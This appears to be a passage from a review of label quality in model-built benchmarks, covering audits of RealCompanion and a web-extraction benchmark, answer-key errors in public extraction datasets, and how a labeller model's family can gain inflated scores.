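Foley divided the pages into a development set of 1,497 and a test set of 511, whose labels came from a more refined version of the pipeline. All seven programs tested on both sets scored higher on the test set, by 2.0 to 6.2 points. Foley attributes this to cleaner labels and a slightly higher share of articles, which are the easiest pages, but the test set has a lower share of articles (50.3% against 53.0%). Reweighting the best program's development scores to match the test set's mix of page types raises its average by only about 0.2 points, while its actual score rose by 4.4. The rest must come from cleaner labels, easier pages within each type, or both. If it comes mostly from cleaner labels, label errors in the development set lowered the programs' scores by several points.

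The best program, rs-trafilatura, is Foley's own, and Foley tuned it on the development set while correcting that set's labels. Inspecting the files where it did badly could favour it, because wrong labels that match its output would go unnoticed. The test results are somewhat reassuring because Foley did not use the test set for tuning, and the program's lead over a rival, Trafilatura, was 6.2 points there, compared with 6.8 on the development set.

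### RealCompanion

In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 27,218 messages in ten people's conversations with an AI companion. Each of its 1,533 chat items contains a message from one of these people, the earlier information a good reply needs, and a reference reply. A model proposed what the message referred to, the pipeline removed proposed references that the conversation did not support, and a model wrote the reference reply. A final model call checked the result.

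Every released item passed that final check. Behnam and colleagues warn that this is weak evidence that the labels are correct, because the pipeline repaired or withdrew the items that failed. They therefore had Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had built none of the labels, audit all 1,533 items, and people checked its findings against the conversations.

#### A faulty instruction

The first audit instruction misdescribed the reference answers for messages that open a conversation and gave no guidance on evidence consisting of the companion's own messages. Behnam and colleagues corrected the instruction and ran the audit again.

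| | First instruction | Corrected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Items audited | 1,533 | 1,530 |
| Items with a major finding | 952 | 633 |
| Major findings only about the wording of the labeller's reasons | 396 | 91 |
| Items with a flag the researchers counted as material | 459 | 443 |

The correction removed a third of the major findings, so publishing the first count would have greatly overstated the problem. The material flags hardly changed, and the two runs agreed on them for 94% of the items.

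People confirmed a defect in half to three-quarters of the flagged items they read, depending on the item type. They also read 119 items without a material flag and found no wrong replies or references. If those 119 were a random sample, at most about 2.5% of the unflagged items are defective, or 27 of 1,087. The confirmation rates imply roughly 220 to 330 defects among the flagged items, so the auditor would have missed at most about one defect in ten.

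#### What changed

Behnam and colleagues regenerated 19 reference replies, cut an unsupported part from 129 others and completely rebuilt 30 items. They rechecked another 108 and left them unchanged. They also withdrew 67 of the original 1,600 items, 30 of them because anonymisation had removed or withheld messages.

The labelling model's explanations were much worse than its labels. In 395 items, the auditor found that the stated reason did not justify the label's claim about where the needed information was. People confirmed 34 of the 40 such cases they read, which suggests that about a fifth of the explanations were wrong. A later check flagged only 7 of the 1,533 reference replies. Reviewers should therefore not take a bad explanation as proof that the label is wrong.

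#### Questions about a source that had changed

RealCompanion also has 3,235 usable questions about the ten people, and their audit went far worse. The auditing model found a defect in 51.3% of them, such as an unsupported answer or a badly formed question. The main cause was that the researchers had rewritten the conversations late in the project, after a model had helped to write many of the questions, and the rewriting changed some facts. For example, a question might mention Tuesday where the conversation now has Wednesday.

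A verifier could have correctly passed these questions when they were new, because the error arose later. This is a good reason to freeze the source text before extraction, as Rosing's system for insurance policies does, or to repeat the check after any change.

Rewording questions and replacing the worst ones cut the defect rate to 28.8%. The model made these judgements, and the true rate may be lower if people would reject some of its flags, as they did for the chat items. The repairs also raised the recall of a keyword search from 0.356 to 0.480, because the questions again shared words with the messages they were about. Recall changed by at most 0.005 for searches that ignored the wording, so the faulty questions had mainly lowered the keyword search's score.

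### Errors in public extraction datasets

Goh and Mueller wanted to compare models on existing datasets for structured output, but many of the models' apparent errors turned out to be errors in the answer keys. They give examples from three datasets:

- **Personal information:** The key labels the date of an examination, 18/01/1960, as a date of birth, and a course code as a postal code.
- **Financial text:** The key gives "complete" as a job title in a sentence that contains only the verb "compete". It counts "assets" as a financial entity in one sentence but not in another that uses the word in the same way.
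- **Leases:** One contract runs for five years from 1 January 2009, and its text gives the end date as 31 December 2014. The registration certificate has 2013, which fits the five years, but the key has only 2014.

Different checks would catch these errors. A string search is enough to catch "complete", and an entailment check should catch the examination date. A sentence in the text supports the lease date, so a verifier that saw only that sentence would pass it. The inconsistent treatment of "assets" comes from an unclear definition, so checking against the source can't settle it. Goh and Mueller changed the schema to deal with such cases, dropping five categories from the financial dataset and merging two overlapping categories for places.

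The examples show that such errors exist, but not how common they are. They also do not show that model-written keys are worse than human-written ones.

### Does the answer key favour the models that wrote it?

If one model family writes and approves the labels, its characteristic errors become the official answers, and a related model may gain points by repeating them. Let *m* be the share of labels that are wrong. Among the wrong labels, let *r* be the share that a tested model repeats and *c* the share for which it gives the correct answer. Then

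measured accuracy = true accuracy + *m* × (*r* − *c*).

In an invented example, 5% of the labels are wrong and two models both have a true accuracy of 90%. The first model, from the labeller's family, repeats 60% of the wrong labels and answers the other 40% of those items correctly, so it scores 91%. The second, from an unrelated family, repeats 20% of the wrong labels and answers the other 80% correctly, so it scores 87%. The first model leads by 4 points although the two are equally accurate. A newer model from the labeller's family may no longer make the old errors, in which case it also loses points for answering mislabelled items correctly.

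None of the studies discussed here measured this advantage on a finished benchmark. The closest is an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, in which GPT-4's suggestions shifted human labels towards its own answers, but it does not show how much this shift changes a leaderboard.

The three benchmarks provide only hints. Foley tested no Claude models on WCXB, so the published ranking does not directly favour Claude, the labeller, but the risk remains for any later test of Claude on it. On MedCalc-Bench, GPT-4 scored only 50.9% in the builders' own test, even though it had extracted the values behind the labels. It might have scored even lower against correct labels.

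#### One-sided corrections

Auditing with models can create a similar bias. If people correct only the labels that models dispute, they fix the errors where the models had the right answer and leave those that the models repeat. Among the remaining errors, *c* in the formula falls and *r* rises, so the scores of these models and related models become too high.

This could affect the revised MedCalc-Bench labels and the datasets that Goh and Mueller cleaned with the help of leading models and then used to test leading models. The corrected keys are probably much better than the originals, but the remaining errors are harder to see and more likely to inflate the scores of the models under test.

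#### A pipeline's mistakes in the key

A labelling pipeline's characteristic errors may come from something other than the model. One task in RealCompanion asks a system to describe a person after reading their whole conversation history. Systems based on Claude, GPT and Gemini agreed with one another much more closely (0.86 to 0.88) than with the answer key (0.69 to 0.70). Behnam and colleagues conclude that the systems understand the person and "then imagine more".

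The paper's appendix suggests a different explanation for the four longest histories. A late stage of the labelling pipeline read only the first 14,000 characters of its input, so the answer key kept only 2 to 6 of the 18 to 20 personality traits per person for which the pipeline had found evidence. When systems listed traits that were not in the key, the scoring counted them as inventions, although the pipeline had found evidence for 83% to 94% of them. The authors had reviewed the key by hand but did not restore the missing traits. The error lowered the scores of all three model families and favoured none.

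#### How to measure the advantage

A builder can measure the labeller's advantage by having people label a random sample of items without seeing the existing answers, then scoring every model against both sets of labels. If models related to the labeller lose more points than other models when the human labels replace the old ones, the old labels gave them an advantage. The existing MedCalc-Bench data are not enough for this test, because the physicians labelled only 50 questions, all of them disputed. With the numbers in the invented example, and if the two models' answers to the mislabelled items are independent, about 540 human-labelled items would give an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point advantage.
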